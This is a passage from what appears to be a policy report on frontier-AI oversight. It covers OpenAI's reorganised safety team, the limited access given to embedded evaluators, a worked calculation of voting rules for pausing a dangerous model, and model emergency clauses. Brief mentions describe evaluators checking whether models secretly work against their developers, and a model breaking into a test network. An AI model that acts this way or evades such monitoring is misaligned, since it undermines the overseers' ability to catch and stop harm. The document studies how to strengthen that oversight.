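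An earlier change may matter more. In July OpenAI had placed its safety department under Mia Glaese, the vice-president for research and safety, as Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* reported. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that this would give safety engineers a say much earlier in a model's development. He has a point, since testers who help decide what to test are more likely to produce useful results. But the safety staff now work under an executive who is also responsible for research that their findings could delay.

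Splitting up the work has advantages too. As TNW points out, a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings and forget them, while specialists who sit with the engineers may notice problems sooner. But each specialist sees only one part of the risk. A model might be just below the thresholds for both biology and cyberattacks, and nobody below the head of safety would be responsible for assessing what it could do with both capabilities.

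OpenAI could make this change without amending its formal safety rules, because Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework never mentions the Preparedness team. It assigns powers to the Safety Advisory Group, the leadership and the board, and assumes somebody will give them good reports. An outsider who checked only the list of powers would have seen no change between June and August. Rules for a body like this should therefore also protect the unit that does the testing, for instance by requiring board consent before management moves or shrinks it.

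It is too early to say that the change made OpenAI less careful. In August the company slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's cyber capabilities might be critical, which shows that the company could still act on a warning. TNW also reports that OpenAI has not said who made that decision.

### Bringing in auditors and evaluators

Since September 2026 the main proposal for checking AI companies from outside has been to embed independent evaluators in them. Anthropic promised to embed them, and Altman said OpenAI would too, with "employee-like access" to internal systems. Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which they promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

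An evaluator does the technical work of testing a model or a safeguard. An auditor checks whether a company followed a set of rules, which may be the company's own. If the concern is that a model could attack computer networks, an evaluator would find out how often it breaks in, and an auditor would find out whether the company's leadership saw that figure before approving the release.

Anthropic began first. It said in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate.

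METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR questioned the method of one of them while agreeing that the risk was low. This is a modest but useful sign of independence, because a reviewer who only wanted to please the company could have accepted the conclusion without questioning the method.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on November 16. The terms below come from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes OpenAI and Apollo Research at length.

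| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | One run at first, with a broader study of monitoring not yet settled |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests of model behavior are good enough | Six weeks, with no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
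| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

Employees have much wider access than this. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else contacts its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation gets serious. An engineer who wants to report her manager would have to tell the company first, and many would probably decide not to make the report.

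OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Some limits are reasonable, because an outsider with access to every message could leak trade secrets or instructions for an attack. But Altman had promised employee-like access, and he presumably knew about those risks then.

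The rules on publication are better. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. If an employee tells Apollo something it can't confirm independently, Apollo may publish it only if OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal. This works a little like a duty to respond, since OpenAI can't hide a question by staying silent, although readers may never learn what the employee said.

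Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired argue that the structure still makes it easy for the company to hide things. They have reason to be angry with OpenAI, but they also know how it works with outsiders because all three were closely involved in METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. The company had accused them of sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. Employees who talk to the new assessors will remember that accusation, whether or not it was fair.

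The narrow scope is a bigger problem than the missing Slack messages. METR had asked to study OpenAI's internal incidents, but its first assignment covers a single training run. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, so the evaluators the company has hired are not doing an auditor's work. An auditor with access to the Safety Advisory Group's records could count how many of the group's recommendations were rejected, check whether the leadership had waited for them, and find out what the board's committee knew before each release.

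No assessor at either company has a published right to delay a release. Giving them one would leave a small nonprofit making policy decisions that nobody chose it to make, and would make a company even more careful about what it showed assessors. A better arrangement would let assessors take an urgent finding straight to the board's safety committee, which already has the power to halt a release. The committee would get evidence that had not passed through the leadership, and the assessors would not have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

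Evaluators' independence also depends on how their contracts are renewed. A ban on owning shares does not protect the independence of an evaluator who expects the company to invite back only friendly ones. Longer terms would help, as would letting somebody other than management decide on renewals. Anthropic's Trust already approves the reviewers of Risk Reports and could do the same for embedded evaluators.

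Courts may reveal more about OpenAI than any of its assessors. California sued the company in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accused it of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI may defeat the claim, but if the case goes ahead, the state can seek internal records about who warned whom, which the company has not agreed to show its assessors.

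Transluce may see part of this sooner. It and OpenAI plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, for which OpenAI would provide information on how it uses test results in its release decisions.

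## Calculating when deliberation costs more than a mistaken decision

An outside assessor may need only an hour to warn a board's safety committee about a model, but the committee may need days to agree on a response. Deliberating can prevent a needless pause, but the model may cause harm in the meantime. A small calculation shows which effect is larger. Its numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real body.

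In the earlier example, early customers already have a model that may be able to attack networks, and five reviewers have to judge whether to switch off their access.

| Quantity | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Chance that the danger is real | 0.1 |
| Chance that a reviewer flags a real danger | 0.8 |
| Chance that a reviewer flags a harmless model | 0.1 |
| Cost of the harm | 100 |
| Cost of a needless 30-day pause | 10 |
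| Daily rate at which a real danger strikes | 0.2 (fast) or 0.001 (slow) |

At the fast rate, a real danger causes harm after five days on average, and at the slow rate after 1,000 days. The calculation assumes that the reviewers judge independently, that pausing a dangerous model costs nothing, and that a danger nobody stops eventually causes harm. The two costs are policy judgments, but the other values are factual estimates, so a technical body should supply them.

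### How many reviewers should have to agree

Suppose any one of the five reviewers can stop the model. The group misses a real danger only if all five overlook it, which has a probability of 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. But a harmless model stays available only if all five pass it, so the chance of a false alarm is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

If three of the five must agree, the chance of a false alarm is the chance that three, four or five reviewers flag a harmless model:

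(10 × 0.1³ × 0.9²) + (5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9) + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%.

The 10 is the number of ways to pick three reviewers out of five, and the 5 is the number of ways to pick four. Replacing 0.1 and 0.9 with 0.8 and 0.2 in the same sum gives a 94.2% chance that the majority catches a real danger and a 5.8% chance that it misses one.

The danger is real in a tenth of cases, and a miss in one of those causes a loss of 100. In the other nine tenths, a false alarm causes a loss of 10. The expected loss from an instant vote is therefore 10 times the miss rate plus 9 times the false-alarm rate.

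| Flags needed to stop | Misses | False alarms | Expected cost of an instant vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 41% | 3.69 |
| 2 | 0.7% | 8.1% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 5.8% | 0.9% | 0.66 |
| 4 | 26% | 0.05% | 2.63 |
| 5 | 67% | 0.001% | 6.72 |

The mathematical argument for majorities goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. His jury theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, applies to voters who judge independently and are each more likely to be right than wrong. Adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right, and almost certain to be right in a very large group. Here a single reviewer catches 80% of real dangers, a majority of three catches 90%, and a majority of nine catches 98%. But the theorem gives all mistakes equal weight and leaves out the time a vote takes.

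*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) treats the two kinds of mistake separately. Its committee accepts or rejects business projects, but the mathematics is the same if "accept" means "stop the model". The group should stop the model when the evidence ratio is larger than the cost ratio. The cost ratio is the expected cost of stopping every harmless model divided by the expected gain from stopping every dangerous one, here (0.9 × 10) / (0.1 × 100) = 0.9. The evidence ratio is the probability of getting a given number of flags when the danger is real divided by the probability of getting that number when it isn't. For exactly two flags this ratio is 0.7, so the group should not stop the model. For exactly three it is 25, so the group should.

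Sah and Stiglitz also found that a larger committee should require more votes, but that the requirement should rise by less than the number of members added. With nine reviewers, the best requirement would be four flags, one short of a majority. Misses would fall to 0.3%, and false alarms would stay below 1%.

### The cost of waiting for a majority

If a real danger strikes at a daily rate *r*, the chance that it strikes within *t* days is 1 − e⁻ʳᵗ. Over three days that is 45% at the fast rate and 0.3% at the slow one. A majority that takes *t* days to decide therefore has an expected cost of

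10 × (1 − 0.942 × e⁻ʳᵗ) + 0.08.

The part in parentheses is the chance that a real danger causes harm, either because it strikes before the vote or because the majority misses it. The 0.08 is the loss from false alarms.

Waiting three days for a careful vote leads to a loss of about 4.91 at the fast rate and 0.68 at the slow one. Letting any one reviewer order an immediate stop leads to a loss of about 3.69 at either rate, nearly all of it from false alarms. When the danger is fast, the group therefore does better to accept a 41% false-alarm rate than to wait for the vote.

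At the fast rate, the two rules do equally well if the majority takes about 1.9 days to decide. More generally, waiting for a majority is better than letting one reviewer order a stop only if the majority decides within about 39% of the average time the danger takes to strike. In the earlier example of an EU alert, five weeks passed before the AI Office had to decide whether to act. On these numbers, waiting that long is better only if the danger takes at least 90 days to strike on average.

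Some dangers develop too fast for any vote. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi (2026), in *Governing at Machine Speed*, cite a report by the security company CrowdStrike on an AI-enabled intrusion that spread within a network in 27 seconds. If harm followed at that pace, the majority would have about ten seconds. A single reviewer would also be too slow, which leaves only an automatic stop with a trigger set in advance.

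Delay also limits how large a committee should be. Four extra reviewers reduce the expected cost, but at the fast rate the benefit disappears if gathering them adds more than about seven hours. Passing the decision up a hierarchy, where each level has to approve before the next one looks at the case, is worse. Sah and Stiglitz expect a hierarchy to be slower than a committee whose members all judge at once. If three levels each caught 80% of real dangers and all had to agree to stop the model, together they would catch only 51% (0.8³). If each level also took a day, they would stop only 28% of fast dangers in time.

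The advantage of an immediate stop depends heavily on how often the danger is real. If it were real in 1 case in 100 instead of 1 in 10, letting any one reviewer stop the model would have an expected loss of 4.05, compared with 0.57 for a majority vote after three days, even at the fast rate. The majority vote is better when the danger is real in less than about 8% of cases. A designer who has seen only a few frightening cases may overestimate how often the danger is real and give too many people the power to stop a model for a month.

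### Letting one reviewer stop and a majority confirm

The body can combine these rules. Any one reviewer could stop the model for three days, and the stop would then lapse unless a majority extended it to the full 30. In legal terms, this would be a provisional measure.

Assume that three days' pause costs a tenth of 30 days' pause, or 1. Of all harmless models, 40.1% get a three-day pause and 0.9% get the full one. Real dangers get through if the majority doesn't confirm the stop, and the calculation assumes that they then do their harm. The expected cost is

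(10 × 0.058) + 0.9 × (0.401 × 1 + 0.0086 × 10) ≈ 1.02.

| Rule | Fast danger | Slow danger |
|---|---|---|
| Any one reviewer stops the model for 30 days | 3.69 | 3.69 |
| A majority decides after three days | 4.91 | 0.68 |
| Any one stops it for three days, then a majority must confirm | 1.02 | 1.02 |

The two-stage rule works because the model is off while people deliberate. The first day of waiting with the model on costs about 1.71 at the fast rate, compared with about 0.12 for each day with it off. Even if the majority took 25 days to confirm, the rule would still cost less than a 30-day stop by any one reviewer.

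It also makes good use of a single warning. When one reviewer has flagged the model and the other four haven't reported yet, the chance that the danger is real is 47%, which easily justifies a short pause. If the other four then find nothing, the chance falls to 0.2%, which doesn't justify a long one.

The two-stage rule is not always best. If a danger takes more than about 77 days on average to cause harm, the body should leave the model on and wait for the majority. The rule also helps little when real dangers are rare. At 1 in 100, its loss at the fast rate is 0.54, only slightly below the 0.57 for a majority alone.

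The stop also has to be immediate. If the first reviewer is asleep and takes eight hours to act, the cost at the fast rate rises from 1.02 to about 1.62. Restarting may also be expensive, for instance if customers leave after any interruption. Even then, the two-stage rule would be worse than a 30-day stop by any one reviewer only if a needless three-day stop cost more than 8.4, compared with 10 for the full pause.

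### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

Independent judgment is the least realistic assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who never talk to each other can still make the same errors, because they have seen the same evidence or learned the same methods. If all five reviewers read the same report of a faulty test, they may all be wrong even if they vote by secret ballot.

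Suppose that half the time all five reviewers reach the same verdict, which is as accurate as a single reviewer's, and that otherwise they judge independently. Misses then rise from 0.03% to 10% under the any-one rule, and from 5.8% to 13% under the majority rule. At the fast rate, the two-stage rule still has the lowest cost, at 1.96, but this is almost twice its cost when the reviewers always judge independently. An immediate stop by any one reviewer costs 3.29, and a majority decision after three days costs 5.71.

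Shared errors also make unanimity much weaker evidence. When all five reviewers flag a danger, it is 99.97% likely to be real if their errors are independent, but only 56% likely if they share errors as just described.

Shared errors matter especially if the reviewers are AI systems, as they may well be when people have no time to review. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models checking facts, mathematical solutions, computer programs and common misconceptions. When one model answered the same question several times, its errors were nearly identical, and a majority of three answers was hardly better than one. Freely available models from different families had an average error correlation of about 0.6.

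Li and Hai also give a formula for the error that remains however many voters a body adds. If each voter is right with probability *p* and the correlation is *ρ*, a majority of infinitely many voters is still wrong with probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √*ρ*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *p* = 0.8 and *ρ* = 0.6, the result is about 14%, compared with 20% for a single voter. Their tasks had known answers, and judging a new danger is harder, so the correlation there could be higher or lower. Still, a body that wants fewer misses should first give its reviewers different tests and different data, and only then think about adding members.

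Disagreement is often harmless. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that a panel of 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time will have at least two members on each side in 61% of cases, even though its majority is almost never wrong. In the five-reviewer example, a real danger produces a 3–2 split about a quarter of the time. A board that treats every split as a sign of confusion and asks for another round of review will add needless delay. The margin still matters, though, because a danger flagged by three of the five reviewers is 74% likely to be real, compared with 99% for one flagged by four.

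### Whether deliberation improves the decision

The calculation so far assumes that reviewers judge no better after three days than on the first. In practice, they would rerun tests and challenge one another. Suppose this raised the chance of flagging a real danger to 0.95 and lowered the chance of flagging a harmless model to 0.05. At the fast rate, a majority vote after three days would still have an expected loss of about 4.53. Even with perfect judgment, the expected loss would be 4.51, because 45% of real dangers would strike before the vote.

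At the slow rate, the same improvement cuts the cost from 0.68 to 0.05. Under the two-stage rule, the cost falls from 1.02 to about 0.39 if the confirming vote is this accurate and its errors are unrelated to those of the first look. Deliberation is therefore worth a lot as long as the model is off during it.

*An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (Goeree and Yariv, 2011) compared laboratory groups deciding by simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity. The rules produced very different results without discussion, but discussion made the results more alike and more efficient under every rule. The exact voting threshold may therefore matter less for a committee that talks than the table of error rates suggests.

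The voting rule also affects how long people deliberate. Chan and Suen (2012), in *Does Majority Rule Produce Hasty Decisions?*, modeled a committee that watches evidence arrive and can stop at any time to choose one of two options. Under majority rule, one very impatient member can make the whole group rush. The others fear that this member will help pass the option they dislike, so they settle early for the one they prefer. A supermajority rule (a threshold above one half, such as two thirds) prevents this but tends to make the group deliberate too long. A single very patient member can't delay the decision unless the rule requires unanimity.

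Reshidi, Lizzeri and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Sampling by Individuals and Groups*, tested similar decisions in the laboratory. Majority rule led to faster and less accurate decisions, and groups did better overall under unanimity. The advantage of unanimity doesn't carry over to a fast danger while the model is still running, because extra days then do far more harm than the extra accuracy prevents. It may carry over to the confirming vote, where delay does little harm. But under the two-stage rule the stop lapses if that vote fails, so requiring unanimity to confirm would let 67% of real dangers through. A body that wants longer deliberation should extend the provisional stop by a few days and keep the voting threshold low.

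Somebody also has to decide when to end the discussion. In *Deliberating Collective Decisions* (2018), Chan, Lizzeri, Suen and Yariv find that members of a balanced committee would all rather leave this decision to a moderate chair than follow a rule such as unanimity.

### Reviewers with reasons of their own

A reviewer with ties to a competitor might flag every model. The any-one rule would then pause every harmless model for 30 days, at an expected cost of 9. Under the two-stage rule, the cost would rise only to about 1.60, because the other reviewers could let the stop lapse. But this reviewer could flag the model again on the fourth day, so the rule should require new evidence for a second stop.

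The opposite problem is harder to notice. If management appoints one reviewer who never flags anything, three of the other four must flag a problem to form a majority, and the majority's miss rate rises from 5.8% to 18%. The two-stage rule does not protect against this because it requires the same majority.

The any-one rule can go wrong even when every reviewer means well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when several well-meaning people can each act alone, someone will act more often than is best for the group, and proposes a principle that discourages people from acting on their own judgment alone. In the example, each reviewer raises a false alarm in 10% of harmless cases, but at least one of the five does so in 41%.

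Discouraging people also carries a risk. A reviewer may reason that her flag changes the outcome only when the other four have found nothing, and that the danger is then only 0.2% likely to be real. If all five reasoned this way, nobody would raise a flag. Sah and Stiglitz argue that members with a common aim will vote as their evidence suggests, but they compare this only with voting against the evidence, not with ignoring it.

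The two-stage rule gives the same reviewer a better reason to flag a danger. Her flag might cause a needless three-day stop, but it might also be the third vote that confirms a real danger. If the others vote honestly, flagging prevents an expected loss of about 7 and adds one of about 0.6. Punishing honest false alarms could undo this incentive. If fear lowered each reviewer's chance of flagging a real danger from 0.8 to 0.6, a majority vote would miss 32% of real dangers.

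When members want different things, some delay may be useful. *Delay in Strategic Information Aggregation* (Damiano, Li and Suen, 2010) models two people who share none of their private information if they must decide at once. If they can vote repeatedly and waiting leaves them both worse off, they become more honest after each disagreement. This suggests that both sides should lose something during a provisional stop, because a reviewer who loses nothing while a model is off has little reason to admit that the evidence for the stop has weakened.

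### Harms that nobody can price

The figure of 100 for the harm is the hardest to defend, because no one can say precisely how much harm a large cyberattack would do, let alone a pandemic. But the best threshold changes at only a few values of the harm. With an instant vote and the other numbers unchanged, three flags are best if the harm is between about 4 and 128, two are best from there to about 4,600, and one is best above that. The policy body therefore only has to say which range it thinks the harm falls in. Li and Hai recommend this method for committees that are unsure about costs.

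In their tests, combining a threshold fitted to the costs with a model of the shared errors reduced losses by about 16% compared with simple majority voting. Roughly four fifths of that reduction came from taking the costs into account.

The same reasoning applies to the confirming vote in the two-stage rule, where two flags may be a safer requirement than three.

| Cost of the harm | Three of five must confirm | Two of five must confirm |
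|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.02 | 1.10 |
| 1,000 | 6.23 | 1.70 |

Requiring two flags costs slightly more if the original estimate of harm is right, but much less if the harm is ten times larger. With harm at 1,000, the two-stage rule with a majority costs even more than a 30-day stop by any one reviewer, which costs 3.72. Under the original estimate, the two-stage rule cost 1.02, and more than half of that came from real dangers that one or two reviewers caught but the group then dismissed.

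If the harm has no plausible upper limit, as with human extinction, comparing expected losses stops being useful, because even a tiny chance of missing a real danger outweighs any number of needless pauses. The policy body can instead set the highest miss rate it will accept. With five independent reviewers and a limit of 1%, it could require two flags to pause, but not three. If the reviewers shared errors as in the earlier example, even pausing on a single flag would miss 10% of real dangers, so no voting rule could meet the limit. The body would then have to find reviewers or tests that fail in different ways.

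## Writing emergency powers that expire

A two-stage rule, where one reviewer stops a model and the others then confirm or lift the stop, works only if somebody wrote it down before the danger appeared. A reviewer who isn't sure she is allowed to act will probably wait for her manager. An emergency clause for the five reviewers in the earlier example might read as follows.

> Any one reviewer may act alone if she has reasonable grounds to suspect that a model will cause severe harm before the committee can decide. She may suspend access to a model or pause its training, but she may not delete anything or relax a safeguard. She shall tell the company, the other reviewers and the regulator within one hour, and give written reasons within 24 hours. The measure lapses after three days unless two reviewers extend it, to no more than 30 days in all. A second 30 days needs three votes, and any later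 period needs four. Nobody may restart a lapsed measure without new evidence. Within 60 days of the end of the measure, someone who took no part in it shall publish a review.

The numbers are only examples. Several existing drafts and laws show that leaving out a whole part does more damage than getting a number slightly wrong.

### What counts as urgent

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that wants to stop companies from building superintelligent AI, published a draft treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Article III creates an Executive Council of governments, at first only the United States and China, and a technical body under a Director-General. The Director-General may change certain limits immediately where "inaction poses a security risk". According to the preamble,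 superintelligence would kill everyone, so almost any delay could count as a security risk.

That wording leaves out the only good reason to skip the normal procedure, which is that it would take too long. A better test is whether the harm could happen before the committee could decide. If the testers think attackers would need a year to use a new capability, and the committee meets this week, there is no emergency, however bad the attack would be.

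False urgency is tempting because it lets people avoid scrutiny. An executive could say that a competitor's launch makes it urgent to skip the remaining tests. The draft treaty has a related gap, because Article III covers "changes" to the limits without requiring that those changes tighten them. As written, it could let a Director-General raise the limit on training computation if she thought some country urgently needed a stronger model for its defense.

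A quick release should still need the normal vote, even if the committee has to meet overnight. Releasing a model quickly can sometimes be the safer choice, for instance if it could find and fix security holes that attackers are using that night. The vote is still needed because nobody can take back a capability once attackers have used it, whereas a company that switches a model off can nearly always switch it on again.

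### Who has to be told, and by when

A governance body can use an emergency power only against a danger it knows about. California, New York and the EU have set deadlines for reporting AI incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The EU's deadlines are in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act.

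The last column of the table gives the chance that a second attack happens before the first report is due. It uses the fast rate from the earlier calculation, at which a danger strikes after five days on average.

| Rule | Event | First report due within | Chance of a second attack by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 18% |
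| California | Other critical safety incident | 15 days | 95% |
| New York | Safety incident | 72 hours | 45% |
| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 33% |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 63% |
| EU code | Death | 10 days | 86% |
| EU code | Other serious harm | 15 days | 95% |

The EU code gives companies more time to report a death than a cyberattack. A company can often see at once that its model took part in an attack, but it may need days to find out whether the model contributed to a death. The reporting period starts only when the company learns that its model was involved, so a company that investigates slowly also gets more time. New York's reporting period can start as soon as the company has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident happened, which leaves less room for delay.

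OpenAI promises in its Frontier Governance Framework to report incidents "within the required deadlines" but doesn't say what they are. It plans to use information from its investigation and repair work in these reports. That makes sense for a full account, but a first warning can be a single sentence. A regulator that gets the warning on the first day can ask other companies to look for the same problem.

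These deadlines also miss the easiest time to act, which is before anyone is hurt. In the network-attack example, the model broke into a copy of a network during a test and nobody was hurt, so it probably wouldn't count as an incident under any of the three sets of rules. OpenAI says it will update the safety report it prepares under EU rules if it has reason to think a model's risks are no longer acceptable, but only after completing a new risk assessment. A separate duty to report dangerous test results within a day or two would close this gap.

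Someone must also be able to act on the report. In California, the report goes to the Office of Emergency Services, but the Act gives that office no power to take a model offline.

### Who may act alone, and what they may do

Under the draft treaty, the Director-General can change three limits. The first is how much computation anyone may use to train a model, which starts at 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The second is how many chips an owner may connect without monitoring, set at the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The third is which research is banned. If somebody found a way to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computation, the Director-General could lower the training limit to 10²³ the same day.

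This gives a policy decision to the Director-General, a technical official, which the separation of functions is supposed to prevent. It is easier to defend because her change expires after 30 days unless the council approves it, and because the council appoints her and can recall her. The recall power is limited, though, because the council decides by consensus, so either government could probably block her removal.

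Article IV of the treaty adds a power with no time limit. If monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behavior, the technical body can pause a training run, or a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe. The drafters may have thought that evidence about a particular run justified a longer stop than a general worry about limits did. But pausing a whole class of runs could cost companies more than lowering a limit would, so the pause should have an expiry date too.

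*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, divides the roles the other way round. It would turn national AI safety institutes into regulators that license companies to train the largest models. An AI Safety Board could order a company to shut down a model, while a Scientific Advisory Group would give the Board expert input. This is the usual separation of advice and decision.

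ControlAI's proposal is slower to start a shutdown. If the scientists discover a danger on a Saturday, they can only call the Board, because the proposal has no procedure for acting before the Board decides. It also sets no end date for a shutdown and requires no confirming vote or later review, so a needless shutdown would last until the Board changed its mind. ControlAI's document is a short outline, and a law based on it could add all of these provisions. For example, it could let the head of the Scientific Advisory Group order a three-day stop that the Board would then have to confirm.

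ControlAI would also let the regulator delete a company's AI systems if the company broke certain prohibitions. That may be right at the end of a case, but it doesn't belong in an emergency power. Deletion can't expire, and it could destroy the evidence a reviewer would need to judge whether the alarm was justified.

### When the measure lapses, and who can keep it going

The Director-General's change expires after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and each member has a veto. Suppose she lowers the training limit, and China votes to keep the change but the United States doesn't. The old limit returns on day 31, although the danger hasn't changed. A developer who dislikes the new limit only has to persuade one government or wait a month.

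The problem gets worse as the council grows, which the treaty allows. If each member independently approves a justified measure 90% of the time, the measure survives 81% of the time with two members, 59% with five and 35% with ten.

Article III gives every council member a veto over the technical body's decisions and doesn't suspend it during the 30 days, so one government could apparently end an emergency measure on the first day. The drafters accept this in their commentary because no treaty on superintelligence would work without both the United States and China, and neither is likely to join one that lets an official overrule it.

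A drafter could keep the veto but delay it. For the first 30 days, nobody could veto the measure. It would then continue for another 30 days unless both governments agreed to lift it, and after that it would lapse unless both agreed to keep it. Neither government would be bound for more than 60 days by a limit it opposed.

Without a firm end date, emergencies can last for decades. Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, so the president both declares emergencies and decides whether they continue. The emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in force in 2025. Congress could originally end an emergency without the president's consent, but the Supreme Court ruled against such legislative vetoes in 1983. Congress now has to pass a law, which the president can veto.

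South Africa's constitution has a better rule. A state of emergency ends after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, and each extension can last up to three months. The first extension needs a majority, and later ones need 60% of the members.

Rising thresholds like these suit an expert committee only if its members learn something while the measure is in force. When each reviewer has an 80% chance of recognizing a real danger, as at the start, requiring four votes out of five would release 26% of dangerous models. If weeks of testing raised that chance to 95%, the same requirement would release about 2%. If reviewers have learned nothing after two months, the problem probably needs a permanent rule, and they should ask for one before the measure expires.

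An expiry date also does little to limit emergency powers if the same official can reissue an expired measure the next day. Article III doesn't forbid the Director-General from reissuing a change that has just lapsed.

### What happened at the World Health Organization

The World Health Organization (WHO) has used a procedure like this for years. Under the International Health Regulations, governments must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible international emergency. The Director-General calls together a committee of outside experts, which advises on whether the event is extraordinary, could spread between countries and may need a coordinated response. The Director-General then decides whether to declare an emergency and recommends what governments should do.

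Advising and deciding are separate in practice. In July 2022, nine members of the World Health Organization's emergency committee on mpox opposed declaring an emergency and six supported it. Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared one anyway and explained his reasons publicly, so everyone could see what the committee had advised and who was responsible for the decision.

Speed has been the weak point. WHO announced the Ebola outbreak in Guinea on March 23, 2014, and declared an emergency on August 8, after more than 900 people had died. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel, an independent group that reviewed WHO's response in 2015, called the delay unjustifiable. The expert committee accounted for only two of the 138 days, because nobody asked for its advice until it first met on August 6. A faster voting rule would have saved at most two days, but letting the experts call their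 own meeting might have saved months.

The committee itself contributed to the delay in declaring COVID-19 an emergency. WHO learned of the cases in Wuhan on December 31, 2019, and the committee met on January 22 and 23. Its members were divided, and several thought it too early for a declaration, which they described as "restrictive and binary". WHO declared the emergency on January 30. Between the meeting and the declaration, confirmed cases rose from fewer than 600 to more than 7,800, partly because China was testing more people. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response concluded in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by the first meeting.

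A provisional measure suits a divided committee. If WHO had been able to declare a one-week emergency, the members who thought it too early could have waited for more data while the declaration was in force. The 2015 panel had suggested something similar, a level of alert below a full emergency.

An earlier declaration might not have saved many lives, though, because WHO's emergency recommendations don't bind governments. The 2021 panel called February 2020 a lost month because so many countries waited to see what would happen. The draft AI treaty avoids this weakness by making the Director-General's changes binding immediately.

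WHO's recommendations expire after three months unless it extends them, and the regulations forbid continuing them past the second yearly assembly of member states after the declaration. Even so, the polio emergency that WHO declared in May 2014 was still in force in late 2025, after dozens of committee meetings. Polio remains a serious disease, and the experts had reasons for each extension, but after eleven years the word "emergency" is unlikely to make a government official act immediately.

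After the 2009 swine flu pandemic turned out milder than many had feared, critics accused WHO of exaggerating the danger. That may have made officials more cautious during the 2014 Ebola outbreak. The review at the end of an emergency should therefore assess whether the official acted reasonably given what she knew at the time, and consider the harm from waiting as well as the harm from acting.

### OpenAI's fast track

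OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the first version of its rules for severe risks, made the Safety Advisory Group responsible for maintaining a fast track for emergencies. The Preparedness team could ask the group to process a report urgently if a severe risk developed quickly. The group's chair was to work with the company's leadership on an immediate response (OpenAI, 2023).

The clause is almost unchanged in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* of April 2025. The main change is that "the Preparedness team can request" has become "we can request". The clause therefore still made sense after OpenAI reorganized the team in 2026, but an engineer reading it can no longer tell who is allowed to make the request, or whether she is.

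Neither version has a time limit or lets the advisers stop anything. The fast track speeds up the advice, but the model stays on until the leadership acts. Since the leadership can decide without waiting for the advisers, a determined chief executive could act within minutes. The clause does not help if the chief executive is asleep, unreachable or reluctant.

In the 2023 version, OpenAI also planned safety drills at least once a year, so that staff would build "muscle memory" for emergencies. The 2025 version gives drills a lower priority than continually attacking the company's own safeguards to see whether they hold. This is a loss, because such attacks test whether a filter works but not whether the person who can switch off the model can be reached on a weekend, which a drill would easily show.

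Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so the clause may change again. A newer OpenAI rule is much better. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that when monitoring raises a serious alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and that the company expects them to pause the activity if they can't.

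Under the fast track, people who are unsure keep discussing while the model runs. The 30-minute rule makes them stop the model before they continue the discussion, but the rule is still too slow for attacks that spread in seconds.

### Deciding before the event

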